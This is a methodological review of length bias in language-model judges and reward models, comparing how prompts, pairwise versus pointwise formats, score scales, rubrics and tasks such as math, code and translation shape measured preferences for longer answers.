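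The effect also changed across OpenAI's models. In CALM's original test, the excess fell from 0.098 for ChatGPT to 0.075 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.021 for GPT-4o. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol penalized them. A developer's earlier models are therefore a poor guide to how its next one will treat length.

These comparisons don't cleanly separate the possible causes, because a newer judge usually differs from an older one in training data, size and general ability at once. The change between generations has the best support because it appeared in every 2026 judge on identical prompts, but only two older judges were available for comparison.

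### The prompt can move a judge as far as a change of model

The prompt is easier to study because an experimenter can change it and keep the same judge. Soumik repeated the length test with two more elaborate prompts. The first required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The second also required scores on five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth). With this second prompt, Soumik showed the judge each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

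| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step by step | Step by step with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o's score rose by about 0.3 with either of the two longer prompts, which is more than half the original gap between Llama and Claude. Claude's score went from slightly negative to slightly positive, so even the direction of a judge's measured preference can depend on the instructions. All five judges had positive scores with both longer prompts.

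The individual changes are uncertain. If GPT-4o's two sets of verdicts were independent, a rise of 0.30 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.4. Using the same pairs should make the comparison more precise, but calculating how much more precise requires the individual verdicts.

Soumik suggests that the longer prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. The criteria could contribute, because completeness and reasoning depth give a judge reason to reward elaboration. But GPT-4o's score rose almost as much with the step-by-step prompt alone.

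A drop in ties might explain part of Claude's change. On MT-Bench, Claude declared ties in 24% of pairs with the minimal prompt and 4% with the step-by-step one. If ties also fell in the length test, some slight preferences that had been ties would have become wins. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose tie rate on MT-Bench rose from 4% to 11%.

The more elaborate prompts also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 65.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 69.5% with the combined one. A developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore increase a judge's preference for length without noticing. Longer answers are often better in ordinary data, so a preference for them might help the judge agree with people.

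*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in five open models: Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr. The experiment added redundant but fluent text to one of two answers. With the baseline prompt, the share of outcomes that moved towards the padded answer was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the model. With an alternative prompt called PBP, it was at most 0.02, so every model was swayed less with PBP than any model was with the baseline. A third prompt, SCoT, made the judges more susceptible than the baseline did.

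### Judges that reason before answering

Asking a judge for a step-by-step analysis is different from using a model trained to reason before it answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-4B's verdicts when it reasoned at length first and when it answered directly. They took pairs from RewardBench with a verifiable correct answer and had another model pad the rejected answer with redundant text.

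| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat questions | 59.45 | 71.89 |
| Reasoning questions | 88.28 | 95.06 |
| Average | 73.86 | 83.48 |

The model is the same in both columns, so its size, developer and release date can't explain the difference. But the paper's text calls the figures consistency, which would mean the share of verdicts that stayed the same after padding, while the table's caption calls them accuracy, which would mean the share that were correct.

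If the figures measure consistency, reasoning made the judge's verdicts more stable. If they measure accuracy, they should be compared with the judge's accuracy before padding, which was 60.09% without reasoning and 78.78% with it on the full set of difficult chat questions. Padding would then have lowered the reasoning judge's accuracy by about seven points and the other judge's by less than one. The reasoning judge would have been more sensitive to padding, though still more accurate. This calculation is rough because the padding test used only a sample of the questions.

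Jayarao and colleagues padded only the rejected answers, so their design also favors any judge that penalizes padding. They did not test padded correct answers, which the 2026 judges in the CALM repeat got wrong. They also tested only the 4-billion-parameter model for bias, so the result may not hold for larger judges.

The apparent conflict with Soumik's step-by-step results may come from differences between the answer pairs. In each RewardBench pair, one answer is wrong, and a judge that works through the problem can find the error however long the answer is. Soumik's pairs contain two versions of the same answer, so there is usually no error to find, and further analysis may only give the judge more chances to credit the longer version for its detail.

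## Is the effect larger when the judge compares two answers than when it scores one?

The two main studies of this question conclude that superficial features often sway a model judge more in pairwise judging, where it compares two answers, than in pointwise judging, where it scores one. Their evidence is stronger for features such as an assertive tone than for length. Part of the difference between the two formats may come from how each one records a preference.

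### Why a comparison might amplify length bias

A pointwise judge scores a 180-word answer on its own, while a pairwise judge might compare it with a 60-word answer. The difference in length is easier to detect than a difference in accuracy. If the judge relies on length for that reason, the longer answer gains an advantage it would not have had when scored alone.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation of this kind in *The Comparative Trap*. In their example, an interviewer choosing between two engineers picks the more fluent speaker, although the other has better technical skills. But if both speak equally well, seeing them together can help the interviewer notice finer differences. Pairwise judging should therefore do worse than scoring single answers when the answers are designed to look better than they are, and better when they are ordinary.

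### Answers designed to look good

Jeong and colleagues tested this on two existing sets of answers. The first was 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. The second was 1,131 human judgments of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. In pointwise judging, the answer with the higher score counted as the winner. This is how often, in percent, each judge agreed with the human choice:

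| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

As predicted, all four judges were less accurate on adversarial answers when comparing two than when scoring one at a time. The gap ranged from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and the latter amounts to only six pairs. Jeong and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but they report 61.44% as its pointwise accuracy in one table and as its pairwise accuracy in another.

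A further experiment tested the explanation more directly by having the judges write an assessment of each answer before naming a winner. In one version, they could see both answers while writing. In the other, called PRePair, they assessed each answer alone and saw the two together only for the final verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 37.6% in the first version and 54.2% in the second. GPT-4o-mini improved from 68.7% to 78.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at 86.2%. Both versions ended in a pairwise verdict, so a difference in units can't explain the gains. Seeing both answers while writing their assessments seems to have misled the weaker judges.

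Comparing two answers doesn't always have this effect, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo did almost as well (53.9%) when it saw both answers from the start but first listed what a good answer to the question would need. Even when judges chose the wrong answer, they often recognized its flaws. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen answer.

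None of these results isolates length, because nobody edited the answers to change only their length. One instruction in LLMBar is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. A 39-word answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and a 55-word answer lists uses in cars, medicine and finance. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them and chose the list as more comprehensive, although the instruction called for a single example. It may have favored the list for its length, its coverage or its grander subjects.

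Xu, Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that length plays a part. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, a judge chose the longer answer far more often than that answer was correct. Adjusting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the correct verdicts from 58% to 86% on one group of pairs and from 63% to 80% on another, but made almost no difference on ordinary pairs. However, the researchers fitted the adjustment to the correct verdicts. If the wrong answers in these groups are usually longer, any judge that makes mistakes will pick longer answers too often, and the fitted adjustment will penalize length whatever caused the mistakes.

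### The same edits in both formats

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, did edit the answers. They tested four open judges, a small and a large model each from the Llama and Qwen families. For each pair of MT-Bench answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The average flip rates were:

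| Style of the rewrite | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolix | 9.25% | 35.2% |
| Sycophantic | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The prolix edit comes closest to a test of length. Its pairwise rate was between 31% and 39% for every judge, and its pointwise rate was between 8% and 12%. But the prompt called for dense, expert-level language with advanced vocabulary and intricate sentences, and didn't call for a longer answer. In one example, a 12-word sentence saying that 15 people got on a bus at the terminal became a 20-word rewrite ending with "the initial embarkation at the terminal comprised 15 individuals". A judge that preferred the rewrite might have been responding to the formal tone as much as the extra words.

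The three pairwise rates are also suspiciously similar. Flattery, confidence and elaborate vocabulary have little in common, but o3-mini rewrote the answer in all three cases. Many of the originals came from much weaker models, such as LLaMA-13B, so any rewrite may have improved the prose. The study did not include a plain paraphrase, which would have shown how many verdicts flip just because o3-mini rewrote the answer. Rewriting can't by itself explain why the two formats differ so much, but it leaves more doubt about whether the named styles caused the flips.

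Tripathi and colleagues also built a set of 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all the rules, then restyled them without breaking any rules. The judges were told to consider only the formatting and ignore length, so a tie was the correct verdict. The pointwise judges gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, while the pairwise judges declared ties in only 2% to 7%. When the pairwise judges chose a winner, the two small ones often favored the wordier version.

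The study's remaining tests used only the assertive style. In one, the assertive answer broke one or more of the formatting rules and the plain answer obeyed them all. When the assertive answer broke one or two rules, its style sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts but hardly changed pointwise accuracy. The correct winner was the same in both formats, and the pointwise judges clearly noticed the broken rules, so this is good evidence that comparison can amplify a bias, though the test did not measure length bias.

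In the other test, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the lowest-ranked models more assertive and calculated Elo ratings from both formats. The edited models' ratings rose much more with pairwise judging. But the lowest-ranked models differed between the two formats, and the pointwise scores placed GPT-4 among them even though it was the most capable of the six models. On these open-ended questions, the pointwise scores may have changed less partly because they were not very sensitive to differences of any kind.

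### One preference in two units

Experiments measure length bias as a shift in score when the judge scores one answer (pointwise judging), and as how often the longer answer wins when it compares two (pairwise judging), so the same preference can look small in one format and large in the other.

Suppose that padding adds 0.3 points to an answer's score on a ten-point scale, and that each score also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most readers would call a shift of 0.3 trivial. Now let the judge compare the padded answer with the original, and assume that it has the same preference and the same random variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that the longer version wins is:

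P(longer wins) = Φ( d / (σ√2) ) = Φ( 0.3 / 0.71 ) ≈ 66%

Here d is the shift and σ is the standard deviation of one score. The √2 appears because both scores vary. Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. Winning 66% of pairs and losing 34% gives a signed bias score of about +0.33, which sounds substantial.

The random variation in this example is realistic. The margin of error in *The Coin Flip Judge?* implies that a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would lower the win rate only to about 64%.

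The formula also works in reverse. If a judge with the same random variation picks the longer answer 75% of the time, its preference for the longer answer is about half a point. Converting either figure into the other requires an estimate of that variation.

Published results for Llama-3.1-8B can't show whether comparing answers made the judge more biased than scoring them singly, because the two studies used different edits and different units. Xu, Li and colleagues measured a rise of only 0.16 points. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found a pairwise length coefficient of +1.78, which looks much larger because it would turn an even chance of winning into 86%.

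### How coarse scales hide small effects

Most pointwise judges give whole-number scores, and rounding often hides a small preference. If a judge's underlying estimate is 7.0 for a short answer and 7.3 for a longer one, both get a 7. Averaging over many answers can recover the difference, because the same 0.3 increase would move another answer from 7.4 to 7.7, which rounds to 8. But a study that counts wins and ties will record mostly ties.

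This is how the preference from the worked example would appear in three formats, for answers spread evenly along the scale. The five-point scale covers the same range of quality as the ten-point one:

| Format | Longer wins | Tie | Shorter wins | Signed bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, no ties allowed | 66% | 0% | 34% | +0.33 |
| Whole-number scores, 1 to 10 | 40% | 45% | 15% | +0.25 |
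| Whole-number scores, 1 to 5 | 20% | 73% | 7% | +0.13 |

The judge's preference is the same in every row, but the judge looks more than twice as biased in the pairwise format as on the five-point scale. Dropping the ties would reverse the order of the formats, because the longer version wins 73% of the untied pairs on the ten-point scale and 74% on the five-point scale.

Rounding could explain much of the difference in ties that Tripathi and colleagues found. If a new style adds 0.1 points to the judge's estimate and nothing varies at random, whole-number scores will tie in about 90% of pairs. A pairwise judge could still prefer the new style every time. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. Such averages are rarely equal, so the reported ties presumably come from rounded scores.

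Their flip rates are a fairer comparison because they are calculated after the scores are turned into preferences. But if rounding affected those scores too, it could still have lowered the pointwise flip rate, since an edit that turns a loss into a tie would not count as a flip.

Coarse scores may also have lowered the accuracy of the pointwise judges in *The Comparative Trap*. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the single number that the judge wrote, and GPT-4o was 17 points less accurate when scoring answers than when comparing them. On another set of ordinary pairs, they used probability-weighted scores, and the gap was under 4 points. The different pairs could explain some of that change, and comparison was still more accurate for every judge.

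The choice of scale alone can change a judge's scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) changed only the format, range or sign of the scale in three text-scoring tasks. After conversion to a common range of 0 to 1, scores shifted by about 0.10 on average, and about 20% of the texts moved to a different category. The padding effect in the worked example would be only 0.03 on that range. Using the same scale for both versions of an answer removes much of this problem within one experiment, but not when comparing results across experiments.

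### How a ceiling can hide or create an effect

An answer that already scores 10 out of 10 can't gain from padding, however strong the judge's length bias is. If the original answers average 9.8, padding can raise the mean score by at most 0.2. A pairwise judge can still pick the longer of two answers that would both have scored 10. An experiment on very good answers will therefore tend to find a length bias in pairwise judging and little or none in pointwise judging.

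A ceiling on scores can also make an instruction seem to reduce length bias when it doesn't. Suppose a judge gives padded answers one extra point, and an experimenter tells it to ignore length. The instruction leaves the bias unchanged but makes the judge more generous, so unpadded answers that used to average 7 now average 9.8. The measured effect of padding falls from 1 point to 0.2 because scores can't go above 10.

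Selecting answers by their scores can also make length appear to have an effect. Suppose each of several answers scores 10 half the time and 9 the other half. If the experimenter lengthens only those that happened to score 10, the longer versions will average 9.5 even if length has no influence. Scoring the originals again would reveal the mistake, because they would average 9.5 too.

How a judge uses the bottom of a scale can also distort the measured effect. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behavior that encourages emotional attachment, had two judges score the same responses. One judge gave the control conversations an average score of 0.289. The other rarely gave a zero, so its average was 1.207. Every test subtracted the control score from the treatment score, so the higher baseline shrank or reversed the effects. The effect was negative in 1 of 24 comparisons with the first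 judge and in 8 with the second. The judges still agreed almost perfectly on how to rank the chatbots.

Two checks can help show whether the top of the scale limits how far scores move. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studied how an earlier score influences a judge, tested whether the shift depended on the original score's distance from the top, then recalculated the shift without the cases near the top. Scores still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling could not be the whole explanation. Experimenters measuring length bias can do the same, using answers whose scores have room to rise or fall.

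The other check is a Tobit model, a regression that treats a top score as "at least this high" and estimates how far the score would have risen on a longer scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used it for people's survey answers. In one of its studies, the treatment raised the share of participants at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The correction relies on assumptions about unobserved scores, so it is safer to choose answers whose scores don't start at the top of the scale.

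### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the two formats fairly, the experimenter must use the same original answers, edits, judge and criteria in both, and convert the scores into implied preferences. One way to do this is to score each version several times and compare every score of the longer version with every score of the original. Suppose the longer version gets 7, 8 and 8, and the original gets 7, 7 and 8. Of the nine comparisons, the longer version wins four, loses one and ties four. The implied signed bias score is (4 − 1) / 9, or +0.33.

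This conversion uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids Yamauchi's (2020) objection in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* that subtracting one ordered category from another has no well-defined meaning. The conversion doesn't undo rounding, so scores with decimals or probability weights are better. The pairwise judge should see each pair in both orders and have the option of a tie.

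If the pairwise score is still higher, the judge may give length more weight when it compares answers, or it may compare more consistently than it scores. Suppose that seeing both answers at once reduces the random variation in their difference from 0.71 to 0.3. A judge whose preference for length is still worth only 0.3 points would then pick the longer version 84% of the time. It would also detect real differences in quality more reliably.

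Truncation controls can distinguish these explanations. If comparison amplifies superficial features in particular, the preference for padded answers should grow more than the preference for complete ones. Some existing results suggest that comparison does amplify superficial features. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs fell from 78% to 68% when it compared the answers instead of scoring them separately, whereas greater consistency alone would normally raise an accuracy that is already above 50%.

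Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, come close to a fair test with judges of synthetic speech. They took 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one wordier, and had the same artificial voice read both. In one pair, the concise sentence uses 7 words and the wordier one 16 to say that other places are also called Perth. Five judges compared the clips in both orders. With ties counted as half a win, the judges preferred the wordier clip 71% of the time. Human listeners preferred it 55% of the time, which is compatible with no preference, but they heard only 18 of the pairs.

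Wordier clips did not consistently receive higher pointwise scores. Huo and colleagues note that some scores were too coarse to show small differences, and they did not convert the scores into implied preferences. If scores varied randomly as much as in the worked example, a 71% win rate would correspond to a shift of only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

When Huo and colleagues padded the concise clip with silence, it beat the unpadded one only 41% of the time, and when they repeated its words, it won 46% of the time, so the preference was not for longer recordings as such. When they added a second of silence at each end of a clip, one judge's pointwise score hardly changed, but in direct comparison that judge chose the padded clip only 7% of the time. Comparison can magnify a bias against padding as well as a bias toward it.

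Pairwise judging does not always produce a large effect, either. *Reliability without Validity* found tiny length biases in pairwise verdicts, though it used only one prompt and one measure of length. To interpret a result that small, readers need to know the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias, is a good example. It reports this figure for both ratings and rankings, in the format's own units and in standard deviations.

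### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric states what an answer must do to earn each score, or lists the criteria to consider. It might reduce length bias by giving the judge a better basis for its scores, much as writing its own criteria helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. It might also increase the bias if it mostly rewards completeness, as the checklists did in the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

There is little direct evidence, because the main studies of rubric scoring changed the rubric, not the answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the descriptions on a five-point rubric, so that the judge read the description of a score of 5 first. This changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of those from the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o's scores moved up or down by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The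 padding effect in the worked example would be about 0.13 points on the same scale, so two studies with differently ordered rubrics could easily disagree about an effect of that size.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) explain such changes by treating a rubric as a multiple-choice question. They rotated the score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no position bias would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. Other judges favored the first.

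This could distort a length experiment. Rubrics often list the highest score last, so a judge that favors the last position will give more top scores, leaving less room for padding to raise them. A finer scale does not reliably remove the bias, which persisted on rubrics with two, three, five and nine points. Averaging scores over several rubric orders works better. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as averaging over ten.

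Judges also differ in how harshly they apply the same rubric. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges graded essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, and their severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A lenient judge's scores lie closer to the ceiling, so an equal preference for length may produce a smaller shift. Katoch and colleagues recommend the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates severity separately:

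P(score = k) ∝ exp( Σ (θ − δ − α − τₘ) ), summed over m = 1 to k

In this formula, θ is the ability of the system that wrote the answer, δ is the difficulty of the question, and α is the severity of the judge. The thresholds τₘ set how hard it is to reach each successive score, and they need not be evenly spaced. An experimenter could add a term for length and compare it across judges without assuming that a point has the same value for every judge.

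*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates a simpler check for sets of answers that people have also scored. It subtracts the human score from the judge's score and tests whether the difference grows with length. In simulated ratings of language learners' requests, with a length bias built in, the judges' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores for every 9.5 extra words. The usual measures of reliability and agreement did not detect the bias. On real ratings, the check still couldn't show whether length is the cause, a limit it shares with other tests on unedited answers.

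## Does the effect depend on the task or the language?

The effect may well depend on the task, but no experiment has isolated the task's influence. In studies of both math and code, some judges score longer answers higher and others score them lower, while translation metrics mostly score longer translations lower. These studies used different judges and edits, and lengthened answers by different amounts, so the task itself may explain little of the difference in results. There is even less evidence on whether the effect depends on the language.

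Tasks also differ in how well an experimenter can check an answer. A math problem has a correct result, and a program either works or doesn't, so the experimenter knows what verdict the judge should give, however long the answer is. For translations, and even more for essays, people have to decide whether the longer version is as good as the shorter one.

### Math

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school math problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model rewrote the correct solution to be "at least 2–3 times longer while keeping the same answer". The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171 and the verbose rewrites 477.

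Each reward model scored all three versions, which gives two accuracy figures:

concise correct accuracy = P( R(concise correct) > R(incorrect) )

verbose correct accuracy = P( R(verbose correct) > R(incorrect) )

R is the score, and P is the share of problems. The incorrect solution is the same in both lines. A reward model whose scores depended only on correctness would have the same accuracy on both. One whose scores depended only on word count, with longer solutions scoring higher, would have close to 100% accuracy on the second line. On the first, its accuracy would probably be a little under 50%, because the correct solutions there were slightly shorter on average than the incorrect ones.

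| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Verbose correct, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose therefore reflects a bias toward long text rather than skill at math. The other four models were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to overcorrection, since developers trained these models on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

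Another possibility is that the rewriting introduced mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and the published procedure checks the solutions before the rewrite but doesn't mention a check afterwards. The last column of the table helps here. To produce it, Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) over verbose solutions and over concise ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from each answer's activations, h, before the model calculated its score:

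h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models. Arithmetic slips in individual rewrites would be unlikely to share a single direction, so most of the loss in those three probably came from something all the rewrites shared, possibly their length or Llama's expansive style. The correction made little difference for Skywork-Llama-8B, and its smaller loss remains unexplained.

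The effect was also much weaker among unedited solutions. When each reward model chose the best of 64 attempts at each problem, the same correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Why reward models may not behave like prompted judges

A prompted judge reads instructions, so a developer can tell it to ignore length or to work through the problem first. The reward models in this test received only the question and the answer. What they reward comes from their training pairs, in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

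loss = −log σ( R(chosen) − R(rejected) )

The function σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected one's. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across public preference datasets. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher, even if the people who chose them cared only about content. With curated data, a reward model can instead learn to favor shorter answers. We can't infer much from either result about how a prompted judge would treat the same math solutions.

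### Code

Programs suit length experiments well because it is possible to lengthen one without changing what it does. The first five lines of this Python program (invented here) define a function that nothing ever uses:

```
def count_up(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        total += i
    return total

a, b = map(int, input().split())
print(a + b)
```

The program still adds two numbers. A reviewer might complain about the clutter, but a judge asked only whether the program is correct should give the same verdict with or without it.

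In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on programs submitted to a coding contest. They used 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per problem, and removed all comments. The judges were language models prompted with the task and one program to decide whether the program was correct.

Adding one unused function moved the judges in different directions. In C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs fell by 3 to 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose by 2 to 5. Moon and colleagues then added more functions to the Python programs and tested Gemini again:

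| Unused functions | Length of correct programs, relative to the original | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

The judge became more accurate on correct programs and less accurate on wrong ones because it called more programs of both kinds correct. This is one of the few experiments to measure how the effect changes with the size of a length edit, and the effect rises fairly steadily. Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging did not remove the effect of a single added function.

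Length may not be the cause, though. The unused functions came from correct solutions to other contest problems, so they also added competent-looking code and made the program more complex. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate length from complexity.

Another of their edits comes closer to isolating length. They replaced the variable names in the Python programs with random letters and varied only the number of letters in each name. Gemini was slightly harsher on programs with one-letter names than on the originals. With two or more letters it was more lenient, and the leniency grew as the names got longer, up to 48 letters. Length seems to be the only plausible explanation for that trend, because the program's structure stays the same and a random 48-letter name is no more informative than a random two-letter one. However, real programs aren't written this way.

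Some other seemingly relevant studies of code judges don't test the effect of the code's length. In *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), the "verbosity" condition leaves both programs unchanged and attaches a note in favor of one of them. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models, does change the length of programs, but it either shortens both programs in a pair in the same way or appends each to the other, which makes them equally long. Its results therefore can't show a preference for the longer program.

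### Translation

Developers often score machine translations with quality estimation metrics, which compare a translation with its source text without a human reference translation. Some are trained models, like reward models, and others are prompted judges. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two trained metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, and two prompted versions of Gemini 2.5.

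They started with professional translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They scored the first one or two sentences of each document, then added the next passage, and so on up to five passages. From one passage to five, every metric's average score fell in every language:

| Metric | Fall on a 100-point scale, by language |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
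| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| Gemini, with worked examples of error marking | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Gemini, prompted directly | 1.8 to 8.5 |

Unlike in the other experiments, the source text here grows along with the translation. This experiment measures how the metrics score long documents, so it can't show whether they give a higher score to a shorter answer to the same question.

Part of the fall could come from how these scores are added up. The Gemini judges list the errors they find and subtract 4 points for each minor one, so a fall of 1.8 to 8.5 points equals between half an error and two errors over four added passages. A judge that wrongly flagged phrases at the same rate in short and long texts would give longer texts lower totals even if length didn't affect its judgment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fall is too large to come from real imperfections in the translations, but that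 doesn't rule out a steady rate of false alarms.

MetricX-24's length bias probably comes from its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. When a version was trained to predict errors per unit of length, its scores fell less than the original's as the texts grew beyond three passages.

A second experiment kept the source text fixed. Qwen3.5-9B rephrased each translation five times, and Zhang and colleagues kept pairs of rephrasings with similar scores from a metric that does use a reference translation. Two bilingual raters then had to agree that the quality was unchanged. This is how often the trained metrics preferred the shorter version, averaged over ten languages:

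| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

These preferences are weak, but the edit also changed length only slightly. The texts were 200 to 500 tokens long, and most pairs differed by no more than about 20 tokens, or 10% at most. Each language also had fewer than about 110 pairs in each direction, so a figure within 10 points of 50% could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 40 individual results are more than 10 points from 50%, and all ten favor the shorter translation. The largest is CometKiwi's 75.7% for translations from Japanese into English.

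Zhang and colleagues did not run this second experiment on the Gemini judges, so it provides no evidence that a prompted judge prefers the shorter of two equally good translations.

### Essays, summaries and other open-ended writing

Controlled evidence is scarcest where longer answers might be most tempting to reward. *Judge Reliability Harness* includes one small test on argumentative essays by school students, which judges graded from 1 to 6. It also applied the same kinds of rewrite to two safety benchmarks: HarmBench, which tests for harmful content, and FORTRESS, which tests for misuse that threatens national security or public safety. The judges there mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about ten answers from each set, and four judges evaluated them. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected one:

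| Version of the answer | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer rewrite | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter rewrite | 47.5% | Not reported | 72.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Unedited copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |

The difference in scoring scales could by itself explain why the judges appear far more sensitive to length on essays than on safety questions (first row). A six-point essay scale gives a judge more ways to miss the expected score than a yes-or-no safety question does. The judges did even worse on essays that nobody had edited (last row).

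On FORTRESS, the share of expected verdicts was 83.3% for unedited copies and 65.0% for longer rewrites. It was even lower for paraphrases, so the rewriting is a better explanation for the drop than the length. With so few answers, none of these differences is precise. Any unexpected verdict also counts as a failure, whether the judge was too generous or too harsh, so the figures can't show whether longer essays received higher grades.

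There appears to be no controlled length experiment on summaries. Its results would be hard to interpret, because brevity is part of what makes a summary good. Restating a point is a fault in a summary, so the target verdict would favor the shorter version more strongly than it does for ordinary answers. The target verdict is less clear for creative writing, since a novelist may repeat a phrase on purpose. The evidence on creative writing consists mainly of the unedited stories that Saito and colleagues collected and ten expansion pairs in Soumik's set.

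### The same judge on different tasks

A fair comparison between tasks would give one judge the same kind of edit, at the same length ratio, on each task. The math and code studies can't be compared this way because the math study used reward models and expansions 2.8 times as long as the originals, while the code study used prompted judges and unused functions. Changing the judge can by itself reverse the direction of the effect, as it did between GPT-4o and Gemini on the same programs.

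*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. It tested nearly 40 reward models on correct and incorrect answers in four domains, each written by GPT-4o in concise and detailed versions. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with the wrong physical principle, and 4.66 when that incorrect sentence also had a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. The factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

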